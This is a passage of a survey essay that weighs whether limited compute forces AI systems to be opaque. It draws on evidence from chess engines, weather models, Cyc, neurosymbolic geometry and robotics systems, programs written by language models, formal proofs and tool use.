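In older measurements from *Useful data*, a page of Stockfish test results, giving the engine eight times as long to think added 218 points, or about 73 for each doubling. By that measure, an 89-point lead was worth a little more than one doubling of thinking time, and so of the compute used to run the engine. In *Stockfish 12 has arrived!* (2020), Larry Kaufman, who worked on the rival engine Komodo, guessed that version 11 would need three to four times the speed to match version 12.

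Comparisons between whole releases, like Kaufman's, exaggerate the network's contribution because the search also improved between releases. In *Useful data*, version 12 beats version 11 by 174 to 217 points, depending on the opening positions. But to reach a nominal depth of 40 moves from the starting position, version 11 examined 3 billion positions, while the last version before the network examined 650 million. The matches of August 2020 are better evidence because they compared the two evaluations directly.

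In July 2023 the developers deleted the hand-written evaluation. Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation* explains that it made up about a quarter of the code, had not suggested new inputs for the network as they had hoped, and could be removed with a loss of only about 2 points. By then the engine used it only in nearly decided positions, where its speed mattered more than its mistakes. *SF wiki exploration*, which reproduces part of the project's documentation, says the hand-written evaluation was about 250 points weaker than the network. At 73 points per doubling, that is equivalent to cutting the engine's search time to about a tenth. However, the developers had frozen the old code in 2020 while they kept improving the network, so the wider gap partly reflects where they put their effort.

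The network also depended on the hand-written evaluation, because it was trained on scores that Stockfish had produced by searching deeply with that evaluation. In effect, training compressed the results of long, fairly readable searches into a quick evaluation that nobody can read. Later networks depended less on the hand-written evaluation. According to the Stockfish project, version 19 was trained on hundreds of billions of positions rescored by a network from another engine, Leela Chess Zero. Leela learned by playing against itself.

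The old evaluation was not purely hand-written either, because people had tuned its numbers by automatic testing. It resembled the additive models used for tables, with named columns and fitted weights. After twelve years of work, this readable sum of familiar ideas needed two to four times as much running compute as a small opaque network to play equally well, and the gap later grew. Chess is therefore fairly good evidence for a moderate version of the claim.

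### A player that does not search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tried to replace the search as well. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict how Stockfish 16 would rate each legal move. The training set contained 15.3 billion ratings, which would take Stockfish about 24 years to produce on a single processor. To choose a move, the network rates each legal move once, without looking at any replies, and plays the highest-rated one.

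On the website Lichess, it reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people, but only 2299 against other programs. In the researchers' tournament, Stockfish with 1.5 seconds per move finished more than 600 points ahead.

Without search, the network may also keep switching between plans in a completely winning position and never finish the game, because several moves get the top score. Ruoss and colleagues fixed this by letting Stockfish choose the move whenever the five best moves all looked certain to win. The network's rating against people therefore includes a little help from search.

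The network's skill is also narrow. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that the network's play drops close to amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the back-row pieces. The rules for moving are almost the same, so the play of someone who relied on general principles should decline much less. This suggests that many of the network's shortcuts work only in positions that arise in ordinary games.

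It also uses compute inefficiently. Monroe and Chalmers (2024) estimate in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* that it needs 427 billion operations per move. Stockfish's first network needed roughly 40,000 per position, so it could have evaluated about 10 million positions with the same number of operations. When compute is limited at run time, the best chess engines use a small learned evaluation function inside a search procedure that people wrote and understand.

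Learned evaluation can still detect things that search misses. In one game, Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and rated its own win as almost certain, but its opponent had built a fortress, a defence that the stronger side can't break. Monroe and Chalmers's network estimated a 76% probability of a draw from the position alone, and the game was drawn.

### Perfect moves that nobody can explain

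Opacity in chess doesn't require learning. An endgame table lists every position with a few pieces on the board and gives the result of each with best play. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) describes how programs build such tables by working backward, using a short, exact method with no heuristics. The program starts with every checkmate. It marks a position as won if the player to move can reach one that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to one that is won for the opponent. It repeats this until it can mark no more positions, and the rest are draws.

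The resulting play can be baffling. One position with king, rook and knight against king and two knights, an ending experts had thought was usually a draw, takes 262 moves to win if both sides play perfectly. For most of those moves, the pieces seem to wander without a plan, and a grandmaster can't say why one king move wins and another doesn't. *Learning to Play* (2026) also mentions highly "artificial" lines of correct play with counter-intuitive moves.

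Every move in the table has a complete justification, because a program can list all the replies and show that each one loses, though the list may branch into millions of positions. The table also has very low Kolmogorov complexity for its size, since a short program generates all of it. People can understand that program fully and still not understand the moves, so Rao is wrong here to equate low complexity with ease of understanding.

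For some endings, people have found a readable substitute. *Computer-Assisted Proving of Combinatorial Conjectures Over Finite Domains* (2018) examines a written strategy for king and rook against king, which uses ideas such as whether the rook is "exposed", meaning that its own king can't reach it in time to protect it. The strategy covers all 175,168 positions with White to move. It is readable, but it may take more moves than necessary to win. Nobody has found a comparable strategy for the 262-move win, though one may exist.

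Endgame tables support the view that opacity can come from the subject rather than the method. They don't show that strong play must be opaque, since a player can win many endings with simple, imperfect plans. The tables for up to seven pieces take up about 18 terabytes, and there are about 90 times as many positions with eight. According to *Useful data*, six-piece tables added about 16 points to Stockfish 11 but only 3 to Stockfish 15, perhaps because the network had learned to play most endings well enough.

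### Physics and learned weather forecasts

Forecasters have a stronger alternative to learned methods than chess programmers had, because physics supplies equations for how air, heat and moisture move. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs one of the best models based on these equations. The model divides the atmosphere into boxes about 9 kilometres wide and calculates what happens in each box seven and a half minutes at a time, so a ten-day forecast takes 1,920 steps.

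In 2023, Remi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind described GraphCast, a learned weather model with about 37 million parameters. It takes the recent state of the atmosphere and predicts the state six hours later, then repeats this 40 times to cover ten days. Training took about four weeks on 32 specialised chips, but one chip could then produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute. GraphCast was more accurate than the physics model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on about 90% of 1,380 measures.

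The Centre began running a learned model, the AIFS, alongside the physics model in February 2025. It reported that the AIFS was better on many measures, by up to 20%, and used about 1,000 times less energy per forecast. Some of that saving came from the AIFS's coarser grid, whose squares were about 28 kilometres wide, so it made calculations for only about a tenth as many places. Adjusting for this leaves a saving of perhaps a hundredfold, far more than the network saved in chess.

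The physics model takes some shortcuts. A thundercloud can be smaller than one of the model's boxes, so the model can't simulate it directly and uses approximate formulas instead. Researchers adjust the constants in these formulas, such as how fast rising air mixes with the air around it, until the forecasts look right. The physics model therefore combines known laws with hand-written heuristics, and scientists can inspect both. For example, they can switch off one process and see how the forecast changes, which they can't do with a learned model because it has no named processes.

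The learned models also depend heavily on the physics model. GraphCast and the AIFS learned mainly from ERA5, a record of past weather that the Centre made by combining observations with short forecasts from its physics model, which fill in the places where nobody took a measurement. Each new forecast also starts from a map of current conditions made in much the same way. So the learned models save computation on the forecast itself, but they still rely on decades of work and continuing computation for their data.

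Learned models have had their clearest success in forecasting hurricane tracks. In a preliminary analysis of the 2025 Atlantic season, Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami found that the five-day forecasts from Google DeepMind's hurricane model were off by about 300 kilometres on average. Those from the main American physics model, which had an unusually bad year, were off by more than 650 kilometres. In September 2026 the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reported, in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, that DeepMind's model had also beaten the US National Hurricane Center's official track forecasts that season, by up to 30% at five days. The official forecasts are harder to beat because the Center's forecasters can consult every model. Lowry's figure covers only the season up to 6 September.

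The equations still seem to have an advantage in forecasting unprecedented weather. In 2025, Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues removed all hurricanes of Category 3 to 5 from a network's training data. The network then predicted weaker storms in place of Category 5 ones. It did better if it had seen strong storms in a different ocean, so it could apply what it had learned to a new region but not to storms stronger than any it had seen. The same year, Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found that the Centre's physics model forecast record-breaking heat, cold and wind better than leading learned models.

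These results may weaken the claim that flexible heuristics must be learned and numerous. If flexibility includes handling cases that nobody planned for, a few general laws may be more flexible than millions of fitted parameters, at least where people know the laws. However, methods based on such laws need much more compute to run.

Combining hand-written equations with learned components may reduce opacity. NeuralGCM, which Google researchers described in 2024, keeps the equations for large-scale air movement and learns only the small-scale processes that physics models approximate. Its forecasts up to 15 days ahead were about as accurate as the Centre's. The learned part is still opaque, but it replaces formulas that were already partly guesswork.

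### Forty years of writing down common sense

Common sense has no equations to start from. Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project in 1984 to write it down in a logical language, one statement at a time, so that a program could draw conclusions from it. The project produced about 30 million statements over four decades. In a 2025 essay on its history, Yuxi Liu estimated that it took about $200 million and 2,000 person-years. That is about 60 statements per person per working day, although staff did not type every one individually.

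Statements such as "vampires don't exist" caused trouble because they are true in the real world but false in *Dracula*. Lenat's team therefore divided the knowledge into thousands of internally consistent contexts. Other gaps appeared only when Cyc produced a strange conclusion. In a well-known example from its early years, Cyc contained the rule that people have no electrical parts. Given the fact that a man called Fred was shaving with an electric razor, it generated the question of whether Fred was still a person while he shaved.

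Limited running compute forced even this system to use shortcuts, because a general method of logical proof was far too slow with so many statements. In a 2023 paper with Gary Marcus, *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat wrote that the team had added more than a thousand specialised reasoning modules, each fast at one kind of problem. This supports the first step of the claim but not the others, because people wrote the modules.

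Cyc was useful in narrow areas. At the Cleveland Clinic, for example, it turned doctors' questions into database searches to find patients for medical studies. It could also show each step of its reasoning in something close to English, which was one of its main attractions. But it never became able to discuss everyday topics in general, as language models can.

People disagree about why. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos called Cyc a catastrophic failure, because there are always more facts to enter and the system couldn't learn by itself. Lenat expected that once Cyc had enough knowledge, it would be able to add more by reading ordinary text. On his account, the hand-written part was only meant to get learning started, and it needed more time and money. Others blame the logical language, because strict definitions don't capture the vague boundaries of everyday ideas such as "chair"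 or "rude".

The evidence isn't enough to decide between these accounts. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus complained in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc could do, and most of its contents were never public. Without scores over time, people can't tell whether Cyc was improving slowly or had stopped improving.

Labour also confounds the comparison. Cyc took 2,000 person-years to build. A small team built GPT-3, but it learned from about 300 billion tokens of text that other people had written, which would take about 900,000 person-years to write at 1,000 words per working day. The learned method therefore used hundreds of times more human work than Cyc did. Its advantage was that the work already existed and training could use it without anyone translating it into logic.

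Cyc is thus better evidence of how hard it is to write knowledge by hand than of how much capability is lost by keeping it readable. If a program could have reliably translated text into Cyc's language, the resulting knowledge base might have been as large as a language model but much easier to inspect. No such program existed for most of the project's life, and the systems that could now attempt the translation are opaque language models.

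### The bitter lesson

The reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton drew a general conclusion from histories like these in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that building their own knowledge into a system satisfies researchers and helps at first, but the approach later stops improving and is overtaken by a more general method that can use more computation. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. He thinks the contents of minds are too complex for people to write down, so researchers should build in only the methods that discover them.

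Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more compute. His chess example is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching through huge numbers of positions. So his lesson is about hand-written knowledge and not directly about opacity, since a search procedure can be short and clear, like the program that builds endgame tables.

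The lesson also assumes that compute keeps getting cheaper. This makes it an awkward argument that *limited* compute forces opacity, because Sutton accepts that human knowledge helps in the short run, when compute is scarce. Stockfish partly resolves the conflict, because only its training compute had to be plentiful. Its network won on ordinary processors with very little running compute, but only because somebody had already used a lot of compute to produce training data.

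Probably the best reply came from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that the successful systems still contained people's knowledge, but in the design of the networks and the choice of data. Image networks, for instance, worked well because people built in the fact that a cat is still a cat wherever it appears in the picture.

Recent chess engines are evidence for Brooks's view. Monroe and Chalmers let their network learn a separate relationship for each pair of squares, since a distant square on a bishop's diagonal may matter more than the square next to the bishop. In a small model, this raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 57.4% to 59.3%, a larger gain than they would expect from doubling the model's size. Their largest model matched the DeepMind player on puzzles with about a thirtieth of the compute at run time, although it also learned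 from different games. People also still choose the inputs to Stockfish's network. Version 18 added inputs for threats, according to its developers, and version 19 added inputs for pairs of pawns.

But this reply is a better defence of human knowledge than of readability. Knowing that diagonals matter does little to explain why a network rates one move above another, because training still sets nearly all of its parameters. Nobody in these fields gave a learned system that had to store its knowledge in a readable form as much data and effort as the opaque ones received. Stockfish's tuned evaluation came closest, though people had fixed its list of ideas in advance.

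Monroe and Chalmers did find some readable structure that they had not built in by hand. Most attention heads in their largest network follow the moves of one type of piece, such as a knight or a bishop. One head always attends to the opponent's queen, and another to squares of the same colour.

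## Systems that join learned search to symbolic rules, programs and proofs

Stockfish combines a search that people wrote with a network that nobody can read, but the network's scores still determine which move it plays. In other designs, the network only makes suggestions, and the result depends on rules, a program or a proof that people can read. If such systems match purely learned ones, builders can use a network's opaque shortcuts and still get answers that people can read.

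### A network that suggests points

Geometry problems in the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, often require an auxiliary point, a point that the question doesn't mention. For example, to prove that a triangle with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C, it helps to add D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD then have matching sides, so the angles at B and C are equal. There are infinitely many points to choose from, so a program can't try them all.

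*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, a neurosymbolic system, which joins a trained network to explicit rules. It starts from a problem that a person has translated into a formal language. A deduction engine applies rules of the form "if X, then Y" to the known facts, and solves linear equations between angles, lengths and ratios, until it proves the conclusion or runs out of new facts. If it runs out first, a network with 151 million parameters adds an auxiliary point to the diagram, and the engine tries again. The program repeats this for up to 16 rounds, keeping the 512 most promising sequences of added points. When it finds a proof, it removes any points that the proof doesn't need.

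The engine also produced the training data. It deduced everything it could from random diagrams, then traced each conclusion back to the facts it depended on. If a proof needed a point that the theorem's statement didn't mention, that point became a training example of a useful auxiliary point. The process ran on 100,000 processors for 72 hours and produced 100 million theorems, about 9 million of which needed auxiliary points.

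AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 Olympiad geometry problems, about as many as an average gold medallist would. Its symbolic engine alone solved 14, and 18 when hand-written rules chose auxiliary points to add. GPT-4 solved none on its own, and its suggestions raised the engine's score only from 14 to 15.

Nobody can say why the network suggests a particular point, but the proof doesn't depend on the reason. Evan Chen, a former gold medallist who coached the American Olympiad team, recommended full marks for the proofs he was sent. He called the output "both verifiable and clean", according to Understanding AI's *A DeepMind AI rivals the world's smartest high schoolers at geometry*. The proofs can still be tedious to read, because the engine uses simpler tools than people do and so needs more steps.

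### How much the network contributes

The original comparison underrated Wu's method, an older technique that involves no learning. It gives every point coordinates, turns each condition into a polynomial equation, and checks by algebra whether the conclusion follows. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, found that it solves 15 of the 30 problems, not 10 as Trinh and colleagues had reported. It solved 14 of those within five seconds each on a laptop. Wu's method and the deduction engine together solved 21 problems, and Wu's method and AlphaGeometry together solved 27.

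However, Wu's method doesn't produce proofs that people can follow. Although it is exact and entirely hand-written, its answers are harder to read than those of a system that contains a neural network. As with the chess endgame tables, people can understand the method without understanding its results.

*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that solved all 30 olympiad geometry problems in one set and 42 of the 50 in a larger set. AlphaGeometry2 uses several networks trained on about 300 million theorems, and an engine that runs more than 300 times as fast as the previous one. The networks depend heavily on the search. Of 26 problems that needed auxiliary points, the system solved 2 when it used a network's single most likely suggestion, and 9 when it tried 32 suggestions without further search.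 Two general reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and a version of Gemini, solved none of the 50 problems, but that test was in early 2025 and is weak evidence about today's much stronger models.

Later that year Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, removed the network. They first added points at random, which solved 25 problems, and then wrote a short list of preferences for choosing points. Their program, HAGeo, draws the diagram numerically and looks for coincidences, such as a point where three lines meet or a midpoint that lies on a circle. It picks up to six points per attempt, mostly from these, and makes up to 4,096 attempts. It solved 28 problems.

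| Method | Neural network | Solved, of 30 | Readable proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | No | 14 | Yes |
| Wu's method | No | 15 | No |
| Wu's method and the engine | No | 21 | Only from the engine |
| AlphaGeometry | Yes | 25 | Yes |
| Random points with a faster engine | No | 25 | Yes |
| HAGeo | No | 28 | Yes |
| AlphaGeometry2 | Yes | 30 | Yes |

HAGeo ran the whole test in an hour and a half on a 64-core machine, using 96 processor-hours. Producing AlphaGeometry's training data took about 75,000 times as much processor time, although this only had to be done once. Much of HAGeo's advantage comes from its engine, which is about 20 times as fast as AlphaGeometry's, so it can test far more points in the same time.

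On a new set of 409 problems, HAGeo solved 64%, random points 50% and AlphaGeometry 43%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaGeometry, which had to keep its slower engine and ran with a much narrower search than in the original test. The results therefore can't show how much its network would add to the faster engine. But HAGeo and the random-point version used the same engine, both without a network, so the difference between them shows that a few readable preferences are much better than chance.

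These results support the first step of the claim, since every successful system needed some shortcut for choosing points. They count against the second step, at least in this field, because a hand-written list did as well as a network trained on 100 million examples. People hadn't found a good enough list before. *GenesisGeo* (2025) objects that purely symbolic search can become inefficient when the number of possible constructions grows quickly. HAGeo does struggle on hard problems, solving only 2 of the 22 hardest in the new set even with four times as many attempts.

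Newer learned systems also need far fewer training examples for this task. *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a language model working with a deduction engine solved 44 of the 50 problems after training on only 13,000 examples. *Euclid-Omni* (2026) used 100,000 examples and solved 22 of the 30. Both started from language models that others had already trained on huge amounts of text, so these counts leave out most of the compute.

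Duan and colleagues also found that one of AlphaGeometry's 25 published proofs is wrong. Its ninth step assumes without proof that three points lie on a line. The mistake was probably in the code of the engine, which is the readable part of the system, and not in the network's suggestion. But because the proof was readable, a person could find the faulty step.

### Robots that plan with symbols

Unlike a geometry program, which works with exact rules, a robot has to cope with camera images and blocks that slip. *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compares a neurosymbolic system with a purely learned one on a version of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. A simulated arm has to move a tower of blocks from one area to another, one block at a time, without putting a larger block on a smaller one.

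The learned system, π0, is a vision-language-action model, a single large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The researchers trained it further on 300 demonstrations, half of which were complete three-block games. They trained the neurosymbolic system on only 50 demonstrations of single stacking moves. From these, a logic program derived rules for when each action is possible and what it changes. An ordinary planning program uses the rules to find a sequence of moves, and small networks locate the blocks and control the arm. People can read the rules and the plan, but not the networks.

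Duggan and colleagues also tested a version of π0 that received a correct plan, one instruction at a time.

| | Neurosymbolic system | π0 | π0 with a correct plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving one block | 99% | 87% | 60% |
| Three-block game | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Four-block game | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Energy for training | 0.24 kWh | 19 kWh | 18 kWh |
| Energy per three-block game | 0.8 kJ | 8.0 kJ | 6.9 kJ |

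The training figures for π0 leave out the model's original training, which its makers had already completed and which also serves other tasks.

The three-block result probably has more to do with how reliably each system can move a block than with symbolic planning. A three-block game takes seven moves. If each move independently had an 87% chance of success, π0 would finish about 38% of its games, close to the 34% it managed. At 99% per move, the neurosymbolic system would finish about 93%. These estimates are rough because π0's failures were concentrated early in the game, but Duggan and colleagues also attribute most of those failures to imprecise movement, and giving π0 a correct plan didn't help. The neurosymbolic system's movement networks had a simpler task because they received the positions of the relevant blocks relative to the gripper instead of whole images.

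The four-block game is better evidence for using symbolic rules. Neither system had encountered this version before, but a planner can work out the 15 moves from the same rules it uses for three blocks. π0 tended to repeat the opening of the three-block game. Even when instructed to put the first block on the middle platform, it carried the block towards the right-hand one.

The task suits symbolic methods because the rules of Hanoi are exact and a short list of which block is on which describes everything that matters. Nobody has a comparable list for folding a crumpled shirt. People also labelled the steps in the demonstrations, which gave the neurosymbolic system part of its structure. Duggan and colleagues limit their conclusion to tasks with explicit procedural rules, such as industrial assembly.

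Purely learned systems can also improve at long tasks. In *PRICE the Action Chunks* (2026), further training by trial and error raised another vision-language-action model's success on a standard set of long tasks from 17.3% to 97.6%. So π0's 34% isn't a limit on what such models can do, though the extra training takes more compute and leaves the model as opaque as before.

Still, hybrids have done well on tasks other than the Tower of Hanoi. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a system for simulated household chores. A vision-language model reports a few relevant facts, and a symbolic search makes the plan. The system succeeded in at least 90% of tasks, and a small model with the search was more reliable than a much larger one without it. *SYMBOLIZER* (2026) reports a similar advantage when the same kind of model reads the scene for a search program instead of planning by itself.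 On a real robot, *SkipVLA* (2026) let classical planning take over some steps from two newer vision-language-action models. This cut the energy per successful trial by 29% for one model and 52% for the other. In these tasks, limited compute at run time was a reason to use more symbolic planning.

### Programs written by opaque models

A robot that relies on neural networks has to run them whenever it moves. For some tasks, though, people can use an opaque model only during development, to write a readable program, and then run that program instead.

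Planning programs, for example, search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, guided by a heuristic that estimates how far away the goal is. A standard heuristic, h<sup>FF</sup>, solves an easier version of the problem in which no action undoes anything, and uses the length of that solution as its estimate. It works in any domain the planner can represent. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, instead asked language models to write several heuristics for one domain as Python functions, tested them on practice problems and kept the best. For a puzzle about ferrying cars between islands, such a function might count the loading, unloading and crossings that each misplaced car still needs.

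On problems from a 2023 planning competition, the generated functions solved more tasks than h<sup>FF</sup>, even when h<sup>FF</sup> ran in a fast C++ planner and the functions ran in a slow Python one. They were also competitive with the best heuristics other researchers had trained from data.

*Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) takes a similar approach in the programming language Rust, and points out that engineers can inspect, debug and test the resulting code. The planner never has to call the language model again, which saves compute at run time. A poor heuristic can waste time or lead to a needlessly long plan, but the search still allows only legal actions.

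The generated functions are readable partly because each one handles a narrow task. A function for a ferry task is useless for stacking blocks, but the language model can write a new function for either. The ability to handle different tasks therefore remains in the opaque model, and people get a readable tool for each task they ask about.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses this approach on a much larger scale. It keeps a collection of programs, has language models propose changes, runs the new versions and builds on the ones that score best, as *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains. The company's 2025 paper introducing AlphaEvolve describes a rule that the system found for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A bad assignment can leave a machine with idle processors but no free memory, so no other job fits.

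The rule, which is a few lines long, calculates the fractions of a machine's free processors and free memory that a job would use. It adds the two fractions and the two ratios between them, and selects the machine with the lowest total. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. On a machine with 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free, both fractions are one half, so the total is ½ + ½ + 1 + 1 = 3. On a machine with 4 processors and 8 gigabytes free, it is ½ + 1 + 2 + ½ = 4. The rule selects the first machine, because the job would leave the second with two free processors but no free memory.

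According to Google, the short rule recovers on average 0.7% of the computing resources in all its data centres. The company chose it over a policy trained by deep reinforcement learning, which would have been a neural network. The rule performed better, and engineers could also understand it, debug it, predict its behaviour and deploy it easily. Transparency therefore did not reduce performance in this case, at least when running the system, although finding the rule required an opaque language model and many simulator trials.

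Other groups report similar results. In *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025), an open-source program of the same type found a way to order database transactions that finished them in 34% less time than an existing method. The new method can be described in a few sentences. It sorts the transactions from fewest writes to most, inserts each one at the best position, tries swapping pairs, and then tests a few random orders in case one is better.

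This method works only if a computer can score each candidate automatically, and deciding what the score should reward can take a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting their goals before it gave valid solutions. The resulting program also may not be short, because a performance score doesn't reward clarity unless someone adds clarity as a criterion.

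### Simpler proofs after the discovery

An opaque search can also produce a readable proof. OpenAI's system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so nobody had to trust the system's judgement. Lance Fortnow noted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that other researchers had posted simpler proofs within days.

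One side of the dispute over inscrutable matrices had argued that a readable description may exist without anyone being able to find it. In this case, complexity theorists had not found a proof in more than twenty years, but once an opaque system found one, people could improve it quickly. Simplifying a proof is much easier than discovering it, because the researcher already knows that the statement is true and has one way to prove it.

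This is a single case, and an unusually prominent one that attracted many experts at once. AI systems may also produce proofs faster than people can absorb them. Aaronson (2026), a complexity theorist, responded to the refutation by saying that the field was still struggling to digest earlier AI results. And a readable proof doesn't show how the system found it, so it helps little in predicting what the system will do on another task.

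### Code and proofs that are too long to read

Some results are readable in principle but far too long for anyone to read in full. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports that GitHub used AI agents to rebuild the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust. One engineer, supported by a team, directed most of the work, which took about three and a half months. At 300 lines an hour, a careful reviewer would need about 2,700 hours to read all the code, well over a working year, so the main engineer can't have done that in the time available.

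Such a program, like a commercial game engine, is still less opaque than a neural network of similar size, because an engineer can usually trace a fault to a few hundred lines and read only those. But when a model wrote the code, there may be no author who remembers what a function was for. Engineers also rely on automatic tests, but these can only show that the program gives the right results in the cases tested.

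Mathematicians had this problem long before AI. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of symmetry, which are similar to prime numbers in multiplication. According to Scientific American, the proof runs to some 15,000 pages, though some people put it closer to 10,000, in hundreds of articles by more than 100 authors. At ten pages a working day, the longer figure would take about six years to read. In *Big mathematics*, Remmert and Waldecker discuss how far acceptance of the result depended on trust and consensus among the people involved. In *Rewriting the enormous theorem*, Thomas (2015) described a group of mathematicians who were still partway through rewriting the proof.

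In October 2026, Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the proof in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, produced it in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. Mathematicians can now be far more confident that the theorem is true. A 350-page overview that four mathematicians published years earlier is a better place to start learning why it is true, although it leaves out most of the proof.

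Checking a proof is therefore different from understanding it, and people can do either without the other. Checking establishes that every step follows from the ones before, while understanding means being able to explain why the result holds and what would change if an assumption were different. The amount of computation needed to check a proof hardly depends on whether people find it clear. Checking is enough for many purposes. For example, an engineer who needs a bridge design to satisfy a set of equations may not care how a program found it.

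But a checker needs an exact statement to check. For the classification, that is a list of groups and some definitions, which mathematicians can read and agree on. If people could state exactly what it means for a chatbot to give honest advice, an opaque model could be required to prove that each answer met the definition. Nobody has written such a statement, so to judge whether they can rely on the advice, people have to find out how the model produced it, or test the model and hope that the tests resemble later use.

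## Handing work to tools and external databases

Once an opaque model has written a program such as Google's scheduling rule, people can run the program without the model. In most assistants built on language models, the model still handles every request but passes parts of the task to a calculator, a Python interpreter, a search engine or a database, a practice known as tool offloading. If a model with tools needs fewer learned shortcuts to reach the same ability, some of the opacity of today's systems is avoidable.

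### One multiplication, done two ways

Suppose someone asks a language model how many bolts there are in 386 crates of 4,729 bolts each. The answer is 1,825,394. A network that answers directly has to produce the leading digits first, although they can depend on carries from the right. Simple heuristics can show that the last digit is 4, because 9 × 6 = 54, and that the answer is roughly 1.83 million, because 4,700 × 390 is about that size. But the thousands digit, 5, depends on all seven digits of the two numbers. A network that had only heuristics like those researchers have found for addition and subtraction might get both ends right and the middle wrong, and nobody could see where the calculation failed.

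With a calculator, the model instead writes a call, such as "4729*386", between two markers. An ordinary program scans the model's output for these markers. When it finds them, it pauses the model, runs the calculator, adds the result to the text and restarts the model, which can then use the result in its answer. This loop can repeat many times for one request.

| Step | Network alone | Network with a calculator |
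|---|---|---|
| Working out that the question needs a multiplication | Hidden | Hidden, but the call shows the outcome |
| Choosing whether to use the tool | Does not arise | Hidden |
| Multiplying | Hidden | Open, since it follows rules that people wrote |
| Passing the product on | Hidden | Open, since the product appears in the text |
| Writing the final sentence | Hidden | Hidden, but people can compare the sentence with the product |

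If the model wrote 368 instead of 386, anyone who compared the call with the question could find the mistake. The call is also a reliable record of the multiplication, because it produces the number that comes back.

In principle, a slightly larger network could do a calculator's work itself. Zubić, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?*, studied models that carry a fixed number of bits from one step to the next. They proved that such a model, given enough extra bits, can do the work of any tool with a fixed memory. Replacing a tool with a million possible internal states would take only about 20 extra bits, plus a small constant. A tool with unlimited storage, however, lets the model compute things that no fixed memory allows. These results don't cover how hard it would be for the model to learn the tool's work.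 For most everyday tools, then, the benefits have to be practical, such as less computation, fewer mistakes or steps that people can read.

### Facts in the weights and facts in a table

Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, worked out how many parameters a model saves by looking facts up. In their setting, a fact consists of a name, an attribute and a value, such as a person, "birthplace" and "Germany". Their first theorem gives the minimum number of parameters, P, for a type of model that must be able to hold any possible set of facts in its weights:

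P ≥ (N / b) × (log<sub>2</sub> V<sub>1</sub> + log<sub>2</sub> V<sub>2</sub> + …)

N is the number of names, b is the number of bits per parameter, and V<sub>1</sub>, V<sub>2</sub> and so on are the numbers of values each attribute can take. The proof is a counting argument. There are at most 2<sup>bP</sup> ways to set P parameters of b bits, and each setting gives one fixed set of answers. Every possible table of facts needs a different set of answers, so there must be at least as many settings as tables. Taking logarithms gives the formula.

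Their experiments used invented people with 7 possible birthplaces, 16,800 birth dates, 213 addresses and 100 occupations, which comes to about 31.2 bits per person. A million such people would need at least 2 million parameters of 16 bits each. Trained models store far less than 16 bits of fact per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a capacity of about 2 bits, with some estimates as high as 3.6. At 2 bits, the million people would need 15.6 million parameters.

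The second theorem covers models that can query a database. A transformer with at most 8 blocks of layers can answer questions from any table, and its size depends only on the number of attributes, not on how many names or values the table contains. Houliston and colleagues proved this by designing such a network. The network matches fixed phrases such as "Where was … born?" to identify the attribute, writes the start of the query, copies the name from the question, and then copies the returned value into the answer. The proof shows that such a network exists but not that training would find it, and it applies only to questions that follow a set pattern.

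The database saves compute by storing facts outside the network, though it also needs about 31.2 bits per person. An ordinary network uses nearly all its parameters for every token, so a fact stored in the weights adds to the work of answering every question, even unrelated ones. A row on a disk needs almost no computation until someone looks it up, and people can read it. For arbitrary facts, then, limited running compute can favour the more transparent design, contrary to the claim.

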